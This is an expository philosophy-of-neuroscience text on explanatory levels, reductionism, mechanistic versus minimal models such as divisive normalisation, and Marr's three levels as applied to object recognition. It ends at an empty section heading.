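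Kistler's main objection to causal betweenness is that it eliminates the levels. In a simple chain, the image causes V4's response, which causes IT's response, which causes the choice. IT's response is a process with an input and an output, so we can replace it with a chain of firing neurons. We can then replace each neuron's firing with events in its channels, and so on down to the smallest events. The result is one long causal chain at a single level, and "IT's response" would only be a convenient label for part of it.

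Kistler rejects this conclusion because scientists manipulate and measure large things as well as small ones, which is good reason to think the large things are real. He adds that there may be no smallest level, and that the concept of causation may not apply in fundamental physics.

But Craver and colleagues need not accept the objection's further step, that describing IT's neurons does away with IT's response. If the response just is the organised firing of those neurons, it is as real as the firing. They also say explicitly that their account keeps levels. Kistler is right, though, that betweenness alone cannot show which level a part belongs to. A neuron in IT and a receptor on that neuron both lie between the image and the choice, so to place them at different levels we also need to know that the receptor is part of the neuron.

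Kistler's own proposal supplies that information in a second step. Researchers first establish causal relations, using methods suited to the size of what they change or measure. They then use location and timing to work out which activities are parts of which. In the experiment with light, the image came before the cluster's activity, which came before the choice. The cluster lies inside the monkey, and its activity falls within the period of recognition, so we can infer that this activity is part of recognition. Because the light acted on a region about a millimetre wide, the experiment supports a conclusion about the cluster but not about any single neuron in it. Kistler calls the proposal a raw sketch, but it fits the way these experiments combine evidence.

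### Does attention act on neurons from above?

Suppose a monkey attends to an object on the left of a screen, and neurons in IT respond more strongly to that object as a result. To say that attention, a state of the whole animal, causes a change in its cells is to make a claim about causation across levels. Craver and Bechtel would restate this claim, like others of its kind, as ordinary causation plus constitution.

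In their example, a man called Hal starts playing tennis, and his muscle cells then use more glucose. Hal's playing consists partly of nerve signals that reach his muscles and make them contract. Contraction uses energy, which leads the cells to break down more glucose. Hal as a whole does not act on his cells in addition to this process.

We can treat attention the same way if we know some of the activities that make it up. One candidate is activity in the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that researchers think helps direct attention and eye movements. In *The effects of prefrontal cortex inactivation on object responses*, researchers silenced parts of this area while monkeys searched for objects, and recorded from single neurons in IT. Silencing changed how selectively the neurons responded to objects and how well the monkeys performed. The effect depended on where the objects were,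 and was strongest when a neuron's preferred target appeared among distracting objects.

On Craver and Bechtel's account, activity in the frontal eye field is part of attending, and that activity causes a change in inferotemporal cortex (IT). Neither area is part of the other, so this is ordinary causation. When vision scientists call such an influence "top-down", they mean only the direction the signals travel.

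This analysis depends on discovering what attention consists of, and the experiment identifies at most one component. The experiment also does not establish whether the signals travel directly from the frontal eye field to IT or pass through other areas. Craver and Bechtel admit that their arguments against causation between levels are not decisive, but they are suspicious of any claim of top-down causation that nobody can translate in this way.

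## Does a lower level or more detail give a better explanation?

If attention consists partly of activity in the frontal eye field, a reductionist will want to go further and explain it in terms of neurons, and then molecules. Whether moving to a lower level improves an explanation is a separate question from whether adding detail does. A model of one kind of receptor on its own is low-level but has very little detail, while Felleman and Van Essen's hierarchy of visual areas is at a much higher level and very detailed.

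### From a molecule straight to behaviour

In the 2000s the philosopher John Bickle defended ruthless reductionism, his name for the view that neuroscientists explain behaviour by intervening on molecules and tracking what the animal then does. *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism* (Bickle, De Sousa and Silva, 2022) traces the method to experiments published in 1992. Alcino Silva and his colleagues disabled a mouse gene for one form of the enzyme calmodulin kinase II. This impaired the strengthening of synapses in the hippocampus, and the mice were worse at learning to find their way in a water maze.

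According to ruthless reductionism, research on circuits and information processing has a supporting role. It can help scientists find the right molecules. Once they have found them, the explanation goes directly from the molecules to the behaviour, through the anatomical pathways from the brain to the muscles.

Colour vision provides some of the best cases for this view. Experimenters gave squirrel monkeys the gene for the human red pigment and established that the pigment made the difference to the monkeys' behaviour. To establish this, they didn't need to know how the circuits between the cones and the monkeys' choices worked.

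Bickle and colleagues now think the early approach was too limited. Researchers changed one component at a time, so they could miss others that mattered. Deleting a gene also affects many circuits at different stages of development, so it is hard to tell which circuit caused a change in behaviour.

Their example of a better approach is a set of experiments on how mice link memories. A mouse explored one enclosure, A, and later another, B. Two days after that, it received a mild shock in B. If the mouse had explored A and B five hours apart, it later froze in both, although it had never been shocked in A. If the visits were seven days apart, it froze only in B.

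The experimenters found that a receptor called CCR5 closes the period in which memories can become linked. When they activated the receptor before the visit to B, mice did not link the two memories even when the visits were only five hours apart. Mice without the receptor linked memories formed a week apart. The experimenters also used head-mounted miniature microscopes to watch more than 300 neurons in each mouse's hippocampus. In mice without the receptor, many of the same neurons took part in both memories even when the visits were further apart. Activating CCR5 makes neurons less excitable, so the neurons that stored the first memory are less likely to help store the second.

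Because these experiments followed a molecule, single cells, a group of cells and behaviour together, Bickle and colleagues propose a "levels-less" picture of the organism. They draw nested circles, with molecules in cells, cells in networks and networks in the animal, rather than a ladder from molecules up to behaviour. All of these interact within a single system, so there are no levels for a cause to cross, and Bickle and colleagues think the dispute about reduction therefore disappears.

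The picture describes the experiments sensibly, but it is no longer ruthlessly reductionist. The main idea Bickle and colleagues have given up is that molecules alone are enough to explain the behavior. The receptor explains when the period for linking memories closes. But an explanation of why a mouse freezes in an enclosure where it was never shocked must also mention that the two memories share neurons, which is a fact about a group of cells. The circles also preserve the relation of parts to wholes, which is all that Craver's levels of mechanism require.

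### Why organisation matters

Mechanists have a general reason to expect this. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) attributes to Bechtel the view that we can explain what a mechanism does once we know how its components behave and are organised. In most cases he sees no reason to take the components apart as well. The workings of a component instead explain how that component does what it does.

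The orientation that a simple cell in V1 prefers depends on how its inputs are organised, which a list of its molecules would not reveal. In a cat, for example, a cell that prefers vertical bars and a neighbour that prefers horizontal ones may contain the same kinds of channel and receptor in the same proportions. They differ in which thalamic cells connect to them. The receptive fields of the first cell's inputs form a vertical row, and those of the second cell's inputs form a horizontal row.

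Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, describes a model that gave the wrong result despite a great deal of molecular detail. In the 1990s, researchers built a computer model of the heart's pacemaker, the sino-atrial node, from detailed measurements of its ion channels. In the model, activity started at the edge of the node and spread inwards, whereas in a real heart it starts near the centre and spreads outwards. But when researchers cut a real node away from the surrounding atrium, it behaved like the model. The model therefore captured the isolated node fairly well but lacked the node's connection to the rest of the heart.

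The same molecule can also have opposite effects in different places. Parker points out that GABA, often called an inhibitory transmitter, can excite a cell if chloride ions flow out through the open channels instead of in. Even when GABA inhibits a cell, the wider effect may be excitation, because that cell may have been inhibiting others.

Organisation can even hide a component's contribution. Suppose neuron A inhibits neurons B and C, and C also inhibits B. Silencing A removes one source of inhibition from B but lets C inhibit B more strongly. If the two changes cancel out, B fires as before, and an experimenter who tracks only B will conclude that A does nothing. An experimenter who alters a molecule and tracks behaviour runs the same risk.

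A complete molecular description of the brain would include the wiring, because it would give the position of every molecule. Reductionists can make this point in reply, but in doing so they accept that the wiring is part of the explanation. The description would also contain a vast number of facts that make no difference to which angle a cell prefers, without identifying the few that do.

### Is the lower-level model more "biologically plausible"?

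*Levels of biological plausibility* (Love, 2020) argues that the phrase "biologically plausible", which returned 103,000 results on Google Scholar, has no clear content. Neuroscientists often use it to praise a model, which can suggest that models with more realistic cells or synapses are better. But a component at any level has parts of its own, and this doesn't make it less real, just as a car's engine is real even though it consists of smaller parts.

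In one example, Love compares two hypothetical models of object recognition. One is a deep neural network that predicts recordings from the ventral stream very well but learns by a method with no known counterpart in the brain. The other learns by a rule based on the apical dendrites of real neurons but predicts the recordings poorly. Asking which is more biologically plausible doesn't help us choose between them, because each fits the biological findings that its supporters care about. Love thinks people who call a model "biologically plausible" usually mean that it fits the data they value.

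Love recommends that researchers name the data they want to explain and then compare the models on those data. The comparison should penalise flexibility, because a good fit is weak evidence for a model that could have fitted almost any result. If the data are recordings from V4 and IT, the first model does better. If they are measurements of how synapses change during learning, the second might. If both kinds of data matter, the two models may tie until someone collects more data.

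Low-level evidence can still be important. A study Love worked on compared two psychological theories of how people sort things into categories. In one, people store individual examples, and in the other, they store an average, or prototype. The participants' answers did not favour either theory, but brain imaging favoured stored examples, because changes in brain activity followed that model's internal states more closely. The imaging could decide between the theories only because psychologists had already thought of them. Brain activity alone would not have suggested the idea of a prototype.

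Lower levels therefore have no general advantage. Love notes that they contain more information, but that we need higher-level concepts, such as "receptive field", to make sense of it.

### What must a model correspond to?

The second question is whether more detail makes a better explanation, whatever the level. The dispute grew out of the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement (3M), which Kaplan and Craver set out in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). It requires an explanatory model's variables, and the dependencies among them, to match the mechanism's components and causal relations. Kaplan and Craver argue that a model that fails this requirement only redescribes the phenomenon.

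In a solo paper that year, Kaplan wrote that a model explains "to the extent that" it meets the requirement. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, points out that this wording is more lenient than Kaplan and Craver's joint version, which can be read as requiring every variable to stand for something in the mechanism, rather than only some of them. But Kaplan's wording also makes explanation a matter of degree, and he added that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Chirimuuta calls this assumption "more details the better".

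Mechanists allow modellers to leave details out when nobody knows them or a computer could not handle them. Chirimuuta objects that mechanists treat these omissions as practical compromises, whereas some models explain well because they leave details out.

### Dividing by the neighbours' activity

Chirimuuta's main example is divisive normalisation, which David Heeger proposed in 1992 to explain a puzzling finding about simple cells in V1. If a cell prefers vertical bars, adding a horizontal bar on top of the vertical one makes it fire less. Hubel and Wiesel's row of excitatory inputs does not predict this, because the horizontal bar should add a little excitation or none. In Heeger's model, each cell's response depends on its own input and on the activity of the cells around it:

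R = E / (σ² + ΣE)

R is the cell's final response and E is the drive it gets from its own inputs. ΣE is the total drive to all the cells in the local group, including this one. The constant σ² determines how strong a stimulus must be before the response begins to level off.

In an invented example, the group has two cells, one preferring vertical bars and the other slightly tilted ones, and σ² is 10. A faint vertical bar gives the first cell a drive of 8 and the second a drive of 2. Suppose tripling the contrast multiplies each drive by nine.

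| Cell | Drive, faint bar | Response, faint bar | Drive, strong bar | Response, strong bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers vertical | 8 | 8 / (10 + 10) = 0.40 | 72 | 72 / (10 + 90) = 0.72 |
| Prefers tilted | 2 | 2 / (10 + 10) = 0.10 | 18 | 18 / (10 + 90) = 0.18 |

The drive increases ninefold, but the responses less than double. At both contrasts the first cell responds four times as strongly as the second, so the pattern across the two cells still indicates a vertical bar.

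The equation also accounts for the effect of the second bar. Suppose a faint horizontal bar drives a third cell, which adds 20 to the group's total but nothing to the vertical cell's own drive. The vertical cell's response then falls from 0.40 to 8 / (10 + 30) = 0.20.

The equation doesn't specify how a neuron could carry out the division. In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini suggested shunting inhibition, in which neighbouring cells open channels in the neuron's membrane. In the simplest case, the voltage that a current produces equals the current divided by the membrane's conductance, a measure of how easily ions cross it. Opening more channels raises the conductance, so the current is divided by a larger number. This has the same form as the equation if the extra conductance is proportional to the neighbours' activity.

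Shunting inhibition depends on GABA, so blocking GABA's action in V1 should have abolished the effect of the second bar. Chirimuuta reports that it did not. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* lists shunting among four leading proposals for how different parts of the nervous system might normalise:

| Proposed mechanism | How it could reduce the response |
|---|---|
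| Shunting inhibition | Open channels let current leak out, so the same input changes the voltage less. |
| Synaptic depression | Synapses from the thalamus weaken with heavy use, so a second bar leaves them less able to transmit signals about the first. |
| Presynaptic inhibition | Neighbouring cells reduce the amount of transmitter that the incoming fibres release. |
| Recurrent amplification | Cells in a circuit boost one another's responses, and boost weak inputs more than strong ones. |

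*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* favours recurrent amplification, partly because most connections that drive cortical circuits are excitatory ones between cortical cells. It still describes normalisation as a computation that various mechanisms could carry out.

### Can efficiency explain what a neuron does?

The same equation fits responses in the retina, V4, IT, the auditory cortex and the olfactory system of insects. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger were calling normalisation a canonical neural computation, meaning a standard operation that the brain uses in many places. They thought a single mechanism was unlikely to produce it in all of them. Chirimuuta concludes that a more detailed account of any one mechanism would miss what the cases have in common.

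On this view, they share a use for the computation. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene tend to be alike, so neurons that respond to them tend to carry the same information. In 2001 Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli used simulations to show that normalisation makes the responses of early visual and auditory neurons more independent, so that together they convey more information. This is a reason for a sensory system to normalise, whatever its cells are made of.

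Chirimuuta calls this kind of model I-minimal, where "I" stands for "informational" and "interpretative", and contrasts it with two other kinds of simplified model. The first describes a mechanism but includes only the causes that matter most. Many philosophers see Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, which leave out the channels, as a model of this kind. The second, found mostly in physics, comes with a mathematical proof that the fine details make no difference, as with materials that behave alike near the temperature at which they change state. Chirimuuta thinks neuroscience has no such proofs. Ross (2014) disagrees in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, arguing that at least one mathematical model of neurons explains in the physicists' way and so does not fit Kaplan and Craver's account.

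The Gabor function is a clearer case of a model without a mechanism than normalisation, whose terms E and ΣE stand for the activity of real cells. It is a formula for a patch of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges. It closely fits the receptive fields of many simple cells, but none of its terms stands for a part of a neuron or circuit. In 1985 John Daugman showed that this shape is the best compromise between specifying where a pattern is and specifying how fine its stripes are. Chirimuuta argues that this explains why the receptive fields have that shape, because we can use it to work out what would have been different in other circumstances. For example, if V1 did not need to convey the fineness of stripes, its receptive fields should have a different shape.

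Kaplan rejects Chirimuuta's conclusion in a later chapter, *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*. A mechanist can accept that a fly's olfactory system and a monkey's V1 normalise in different ways. Each then has its own mechanistic explanation, and the fact that one equation describes both doesn't explain how either works. Mechanists can add that efficiency may explain why animals came to have neurons that normalise, but not how a particular neuron does it.

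Chirimuuta largely agrees with the second point, and compares the two kinds of explanation to the evolutionary and immediate causes that the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished. The remaining disagreement is over whether Kaplan and Craver's requirement applies to every explanation in neuroscience or only to explanations of how something works. The narrower version is easier to defend, because the structure of natural scenes surely helps explain why V1 cells respond as they do.

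Explanations by efficiency also have a weakness, because showing that normalisation is useful does not show that neurons normalise for that reason. Researchers have proposed at least six functions for it, including making neurons more sensitive, sharpening their tuning and reducing redundancy. To find out which of these explains its presence in V1, they would need evidence about how evolution, development or recent experience shaped the cells. Adaptation is one source of such evidence. Chirimuuta cites work suggesting that early visual neurons adjust how they reduce redundancy as the images they encounter change.

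More recent work also suggests that the equation leaves out details that matter even for describing V1. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a version of the model to the responses of macaque neurons to natural images. It predicted the responses better than several simpler models, and the neighbours' influence on a cell depended on which angles they preferred. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* found that the scale, tuning and timing of normalisation differ between the layers of V1. Details about molecules may help too. Aqil, Knapen and Dumoulin (2024), in *Computational model links normalization to chemoarchitecture in the human visual system*, compared the model's parameters across the human visual system with maps of receptor density and found evidence of a relationship. Because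 the study compared maps and didn't intervene on the receptors, it doesn't show that they cause the differences in the parameters.

### Only the relevant details

Craver denies ever having held that more details are always better. He points out that he acknowledged in 2006 that a complete explanation would often be too unwieldy to use (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*). In 2020 Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller answer, arguing that only relevant details improve an explanation. Which details are relevant depends on the exact phenomenon being explained, which they state as a contrast between what happened and some alternative.

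This works well for normalisation. If we ask why a cell's response is 0.20 instead of 0.40 when both bars are present, the activity of the neighbouring cells is relevant, but the transmitter they use may not be. If we ask why the response to two bars stays low instead of recovering after a drug blocks GABA, the transmitter matters a great deal. Adding the colour of the cell's stain under a microscope would not improve either answer.

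Franklin-Hall's objection, which she made before Craver and Kaplan's reply, is that mechanists never provide a general way to tell the right details from the wrong ones. She asks how to explain why a neuron releases neurotransmitter when neurotransmitter reaches its dendrites. The textbook explanation describes receptors, channels, ions and the spread of the voltage change along the cell. She then invents three bad models, all of which correctly predict when the neuron will release transmitter:

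- The first mentions a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the binding of transmitter but has no effect on what follows.
- The second divides the neuron into four large chunks, and says that a change in each chunk causes a change in the next.
- The third describes the movements of all the neuron's atoms.

Interventions can rule out the first model, because stopping the vibration would not stop the release. The second is harder to reject because the quarters of the neuron pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability. Changing one quarter can change what the whole neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what each quarter does. A quarter of IT marked off by two arbitrary straight cuts would also pass, since silencing it would probably impair recognition and showing an image would activate it.

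The atomic model raises what Franklin-Hall calls the stop problem. Mechanists say that we improve on a black box by looking at the parts inside it, but the same reasoning suggests looking inside the parts as well, and it doesn't tell us where to stop. Limiting the explanation to relevant details doesn't solve this, because every lower level has relevant details too. Changing a neuron's channels changes its firing, and changing the atoms in a channel changes how it opens.

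James Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance helps here. Suppose coarse and fine facts both affect an outcome. The fine facts are irrelevant given the coarse ones if changing them makes no difference to the outcome as long as the coarse facts stay the same. For example, the pressure of a gas depends on its molecules, but rearranging them hardly affects the pressure once the temperature, volume and quantity of the gas are fixed.

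Bickle and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment with the same structure. A mouse without CCR5 would normally link memories formed days apart, but in this experiment the two groups of neurons are artificially kept from overlapping. They expect that the mouse would not link the memories. If CCR5 affects linking only through this overlap, then once the overlap is fixed, it no longer matters whether the mouse has CCR5. In that case, an explanation of why a mouse links the memories can stop at the overlap.

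Experiments can therefore test how much detail an explanation needs. The normalisation equation implies that only the total drive to the group matters, so a total of 30 should have the same effect whether it comes from one cell or several. The macaque results suggest that this is wrong in V1, because neighbours that prefer certain angles have more influence than others. An accurate model of V1 therefore has to include the neighbours' preferred angles. If the transmitter makes no further difference once the neighbours' influence is fixed, the model can leave it out.

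But conditional irrelevance does not rule out the quarter-neurons, because once we know the state of each quarter, the details inside it may also make no further difference to whether the neuron releases transmitter. Conditional irrelevance can also seem to justify too little detail. Kar and DiCarlo's type i model is not enough when an explanation must also cover damage to areas such as V4. It might appear to be enough for a healthy brain, because once we know the image, events inside the ventral stream add hardly anything to a prediction of the monkey's choice.

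Franklin-Hall is therefore right that mechanists lack a rule that picks out the one correct set of parts for every purpose. A researcher has a better basis for choosing parts after saying which contrast needs explaining and which changes the explanation should cover. If the explanation should cover many neurons, channels are usually better parts than quarters of a neuron, because a drug that blocks calcium channels has a similar effect on those channels in many neurons, while findings about one neuron's second quarter may not apply to any other cell.

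### A model too complicated to understand

Some projects have nevertheless aimed for as much detail as possible. The Human Brain Project set out to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer. Parker gives an example of what can go wrong even with a very small circuit. The pyloric network, a group of neurons in crabs, lobsters and other crustaceans, produces a steady rhythm that moves part of the stomach. It is arguably the best-understood neural circuit in any animal. Models usually include three groups of its neurons, but Greenberg and Manor built a model with five types of neuron and their connections.

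Greenberg and Manor's model had almost 50 linked equations. It showed that the normal rhythm requires a particular potassium current together with synapses that weaken briefly after use. But they could not work out from the equations how the two combined to produce the rhythm. They went back to a simpler model, and wrote that its main result was "difficult to discern in the detailed model because of its complexity".

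A mechanist can call this a limit on human understanding rather than a fault in the explanation. The large model still contained the relevant facts, and someone with a better memory might have followed them. Chirimuuta instead argues in a later book that scientists can explain a complex world only by simplifying it, according to Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* A similar disagreement arises over artificial networks with millions of trained connections.

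Another finding about the same circuit suggests that memory is not the only problem. In a simulation with three neurons, eight types of ion channel and seven types of synapse, about four million different combinations of values produced the normal rhythm. A model with the exact values from one lobster would be more detailed than a general one, but it would not show that another lobster with quite different values could have the same rhythm. To explain that, researchers must compare many combinations to find which balances between the values matter.

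Greenberg and Manor's large model was still useful because it let them identify the two ingredients that the rhythm needed. They could not have done this with a model that left either one out. Researchers can also test a simplified model by putting the missing details back and checking whether its predictions still hold, even if nobody can follow all 50 equations.

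## Can recognition be explained without its neural parts?

Many psychologists have modelled object recognition as a set of steps, such as finding corners and comparing shapes, without specifying which cells or brain areas carry them out. Some philosophers think such a model can explain recognition as it stands. Others think it is unfinished until someone finds the neural parts. Both sides start from the work of David Marr, who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s.

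### Three questions about an edge

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, argued that fully understanding any information-processing system involves three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical device that carries out the steps.

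Marr's simplest example is a cash register. It computes addition because addition fits the rules we expect a bill to follow, such as the rule that the order of the items doesn't affect the total. It represents prices as decimal numerals and adds them column by column, carrying where necessary. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps using very different hardware.

In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) applied this approach to vision. Sharp changes in an image's brightness usually occur where something changes in the physical world, such as where an object ends, a surface bends or a shadow falls. A system that finds where brightness changes fastest will therefore usually find these physical changes.

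One way to find them is to look at how the slope of the brightness changes. The invented example below is a row of eight points that crosses from a dark surface to a lighter one. The last line subtracts each step in brightness from the next step.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Change in slope | | 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | |

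The change in slope goes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness rises most steeply. Marr and Hildreth call such a place a zero-crossing.

A real image contains changes at many scales, from gradual shading to fine grain, so the system first has to blur it. Marr and Hildreth replace each point by an average of its neighbours, with weights that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian). They chose this curve because it is the best compromise between removing finer changes and keeping the remaining ones in the right place. Blurring and measuring the change in slope then combine into one filter:

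∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) × (1 − r²/2σ²) × e^(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the filter's centre and σ sets the amount of blur. The weights are negative out to about 1.4σ from the centre and positive beyond that, fading towards zero with distance. The system multiplies the brightness at each point by the weight there, adds up the results, and repeats this across the image. Edges should lie where the total changes sign.

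That is the computational level. At the algorithmic level, Marr and Hildreth propose applying the filter in at least two sizes and recording each short run of zero-crossings with its position, orientation and slope. Runs that coincide at neighbouring filter sizes count as evidence of a physical edge. This check is useful because zero-crossings also occur where there is no obvious edge, as *Zero Crossing Detector* notes. The system could instead measure the change in slope separately in several directions, but Marr and Hildreth preferred the round filter because it needs less computation.

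Marr and Hildreth suggest that the filter is implemented by the cells that carry signals from the thalamus to V1, whose round receptive fields have nearly the same shape as the filter. ON-centre cells would signal totals of one sign and OFF-centre cells totals of the other. If an ON-centre cell and a neighbouring OFF-centre cell are both active, a zero-crossing must lie between them. A simple cell could therefore detect an edge if it received input from one row of each kind and fired only when both rows were active. The rows of inputs that Alonso and colleagues later found in cats are compatible with this proposal, but they fit Hubel and Wiesel's equally well, and theirs doesn't require both rows to be active.

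### Three perspectives on one system

A simple cell is part of V1, but the formula for the filter describes what certain cells do and is not part of anything in V1. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver accordingly say that Marr's upper two levels "do not describe component/sub-component relations", as quoted in Shagrir and Bechtel's *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*. One can ask all three of Marr's questions about the retina, V1 or a single neuron. The number three is not essential either. Marr (1976) listed four levels in a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, because he separated the choice of a mechanism from its realisation in hardware.

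Marr assigned anatomy, synapses, spikes, inhibition and most of neurophysiology to the implementation level. Neuroscientists therefore complain that the scheme puts their whole subject into one level, from the molecules in a rod to Felleman and Van Essen's map of visual areas. The complaint is fair if researchers use the scheme as a guide to how the brain is organised. It has less force if they ask Marr's three questions about each part separately, because a neuron then has its own computation and is also part of the hardware for a larger one.

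Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so that some phenomena need explaining at just one or two of them. Afterimages, for instance, have mainly to do with the physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation may be a neural circuit with two stable states, but Marr wrote that few people would be satisfied by an account that didn't mention that the drawing fits two different solid objects.

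### Does the hardware matter?

The best-known argument for explaining the mind without the brain appeals to multiple realisation, here the possibility that very different physical systems follow the same algorithm. Hilary Putnam made the point in 1975 when he wrote that "we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter." If a brain and a computer recognised cups by the same steps, an explanation in terms of neurons would apply only to the brain and leave out what the two had in common.

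Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, trace much of this argument's appeal to digital computers. The same computer hardware can play chess or sort names, depending on the program it runs. Many early cognitive scientists thought the brain was this kind of computer and concluded that they could work out its programs without studying the brain itself.

Vision provides possible cases of multiple realisation, such as people who pass the same colour test with different cone pigments, or the various circuits that may carry out normalisation. But two systems with the same capacity need not follow the same steps.

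Marr had to choose between algorithms for stereo vision, which judges depth by comparing the two eyes' images. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two for the same computation, in 1976 and 1979. Experiments on what people see convinced them that the brain uses something like the second, not the first. Behavioural evidence was enough to choose between these two, but when algorithms predict the same behaviour, researchers may have to look inside the brain.

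The hardware also affects which algorithms are practical. Marr pointed out that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as gates. Algorithms that do many things at once are therefore better suited to brains than to conventional computers. Multiple realisation supports leaving neurons out of an explanation of what brains and computers share, but neural evidence can still bear on which explanation is true of people.

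### Recognition by simple volumes

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise an object by dividing its image into simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. There are at most 36 kinds of these "geons", and the visual system can identify them from properties of edges, such as whether they are curved or straight. Recognition also depends on how the geons are arranged. A cup and a bucket may both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, but the cup's handle is at the side and the bucket's is on top.

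In 1992 John Hummel and Irving Biederman turned the idea into a working artificial network called JIM, for "John and Irv's Model". Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011), describes its seven layers:

| Layer | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | the edges in a line drawing |
| 2 | corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions |
| 3 | attributes of each geon, such as its size and whether its axis is straight or curved |
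| 4 and 5 | relations between geons, such as "above" and "beside" |
| 6 | each geon together with its relations to the others |
| 7 | the object |

When the drawing shows a cone on top of a block, the network must track which attributes belong to which volume. JIM does this by making units that represent the same geon fire at the same time, using connections called Fast Enabling Links. In the model these links work infinitely fast, which Hummel and Biederman knew was impossible.

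Like people, JIM recognises an object about as well as before when its picture is resized, moved or mirror-reversed, but does worse when the picture is turned on its side.

Weiskopf thinks that JIM can explain these results even if its components do not match separate parts of the brain. The visual cortex may have no distinct maps for corners, axes and filled regions. JIM's layers group processes by what they do, and these groupings may cut across anatomical ones. The Fast Enabling Links are a useful fiction. Distant groups of neurons sometimes synchronise, so something performs the links' function, but not through infinitely fast connections.

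According to Weiskopf, such a model goes beyond describing behaviour because researchers can use it to work out what would happen if things were different. Without its layers for spatial relations, for example, JIM should confuse the cup with the bucket. They can also confirm such a model or reject it in favour of a rival, as they would a model of a mechanism.

### Is it enough to state the function?

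In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Frances Egan defends function-theoretic explanation, which can leave out even the intermediate steps. The theorist specifies a mathematical function that the system computes and explains how, in the system's normal environment, computing it amounts to exercising the capacity being explained. Egan's examples include Marr's edge filter and reaching for an object. In reaching, the brain may work out the required movement by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of the body's midline and the cup is 30 centimetres to the right, the hand must move 20 centimetres to the right.

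In earlier papers, Egan argued that the mathematics provides the explanation, and that describing its inputs as light and its outputs as edges is only a "gloss". A device that has nothing to do with light could use the same filter.

A function can explain a pattern of successes and mistakes. One can calculate from the filter's formula which faint or crowded edges a system will miss, whatever its hardware. But like Kar and DiCarlo's type i model, a function cannot predict what will happen when a particular part fails. Egan's kind of explanation may be enough to explain why a person misses certain edges, but it isn't enough to explain why they began to miss them after a stroke.

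### Sketches waiting for details?

Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that psychological models are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms. They focus on functional analysis, which explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, such as long division into copying, multiplying and subtracting. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini's summary of the argument, concludes that psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms. A psychologist's model leaves out some of the structure, and becomes a full mechanistic explanation when researchers fill it in. Barberis notes that the argument is meant to refute the autonomy of psychology by denying that its explanations are a distinct kind.

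Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, applies the argument to JIM. JIM's Fast Enabling Links stand in for a missing account of how neurons synchronise, and are not an explanation themselves. They are still useful because they raise questions, such as whether real neurons can fire in step without making one another more active. Povich also argues that a mechanism's parts can be spread across the brain, and that imaging can find them.

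One case compares two models of how people learn categories. ALCOVE stores every example separately, while SUSTAIN can combine similar examples into clusters. People learned to sort drawings of eight beetles into two groups. Six beetles followed a simple rule, such as "thick legs live in hole A", and two were exceptions. SUSTAIN predicted that people would recognise the exceptions more easily, whereas ALCOVE predicted no difference. The researchers calculated each model's recognition signal on each trial and looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, followed SUSTAIN's signal but not ALCOVE's.

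This is good evidence that brain imaging can help choose between psychological models. It is weaker evidence that the models are sketches, since a correlation between brain activity and one of a model's variables doesn't establish that the active region is the corresponding component. Weiskopf could accept the result as evidence for SUSTAIN without accepting that SUSTAIN is explanatory only because it matches the brain.

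Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, objects that psychologists do not develop their models by filling in missing parts. When they improved early models of attention as a filter, they produced better models of the same kind. Neurobiologists studying the sodium channel, by contrast, did add structural details. A gap in JIM supports Stinson's point. Hummel and Biederman gave the network the axes of symmetry by hand because computing them was too difficult. The obvious way to fill this gap is to add a method for finding the axes, which can be specified without referring to neurons.

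The word "sketch" therefore seems too broad. JIM is incomplete as an account of the brain, but some of what it lacks is psychological.

Boone and Piccinini think that research has moved on from the old division in which psychologists studied cognition and neuroscientists studied the hardware. Cognitive neuroscientists now explain cognition by mechanisms at many levels, from brain systems to the parts of neurons, and no single level counts as the cognitive one. Much of the research on IT is of this kind, including Rajalingham and DiCarlo's silencing experiments. But the success of such research doesn't prove that every good explanation needs neural details. A psychologist can still explain, without recording from IT, why people confuse two shapes.

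### What the environment contributes

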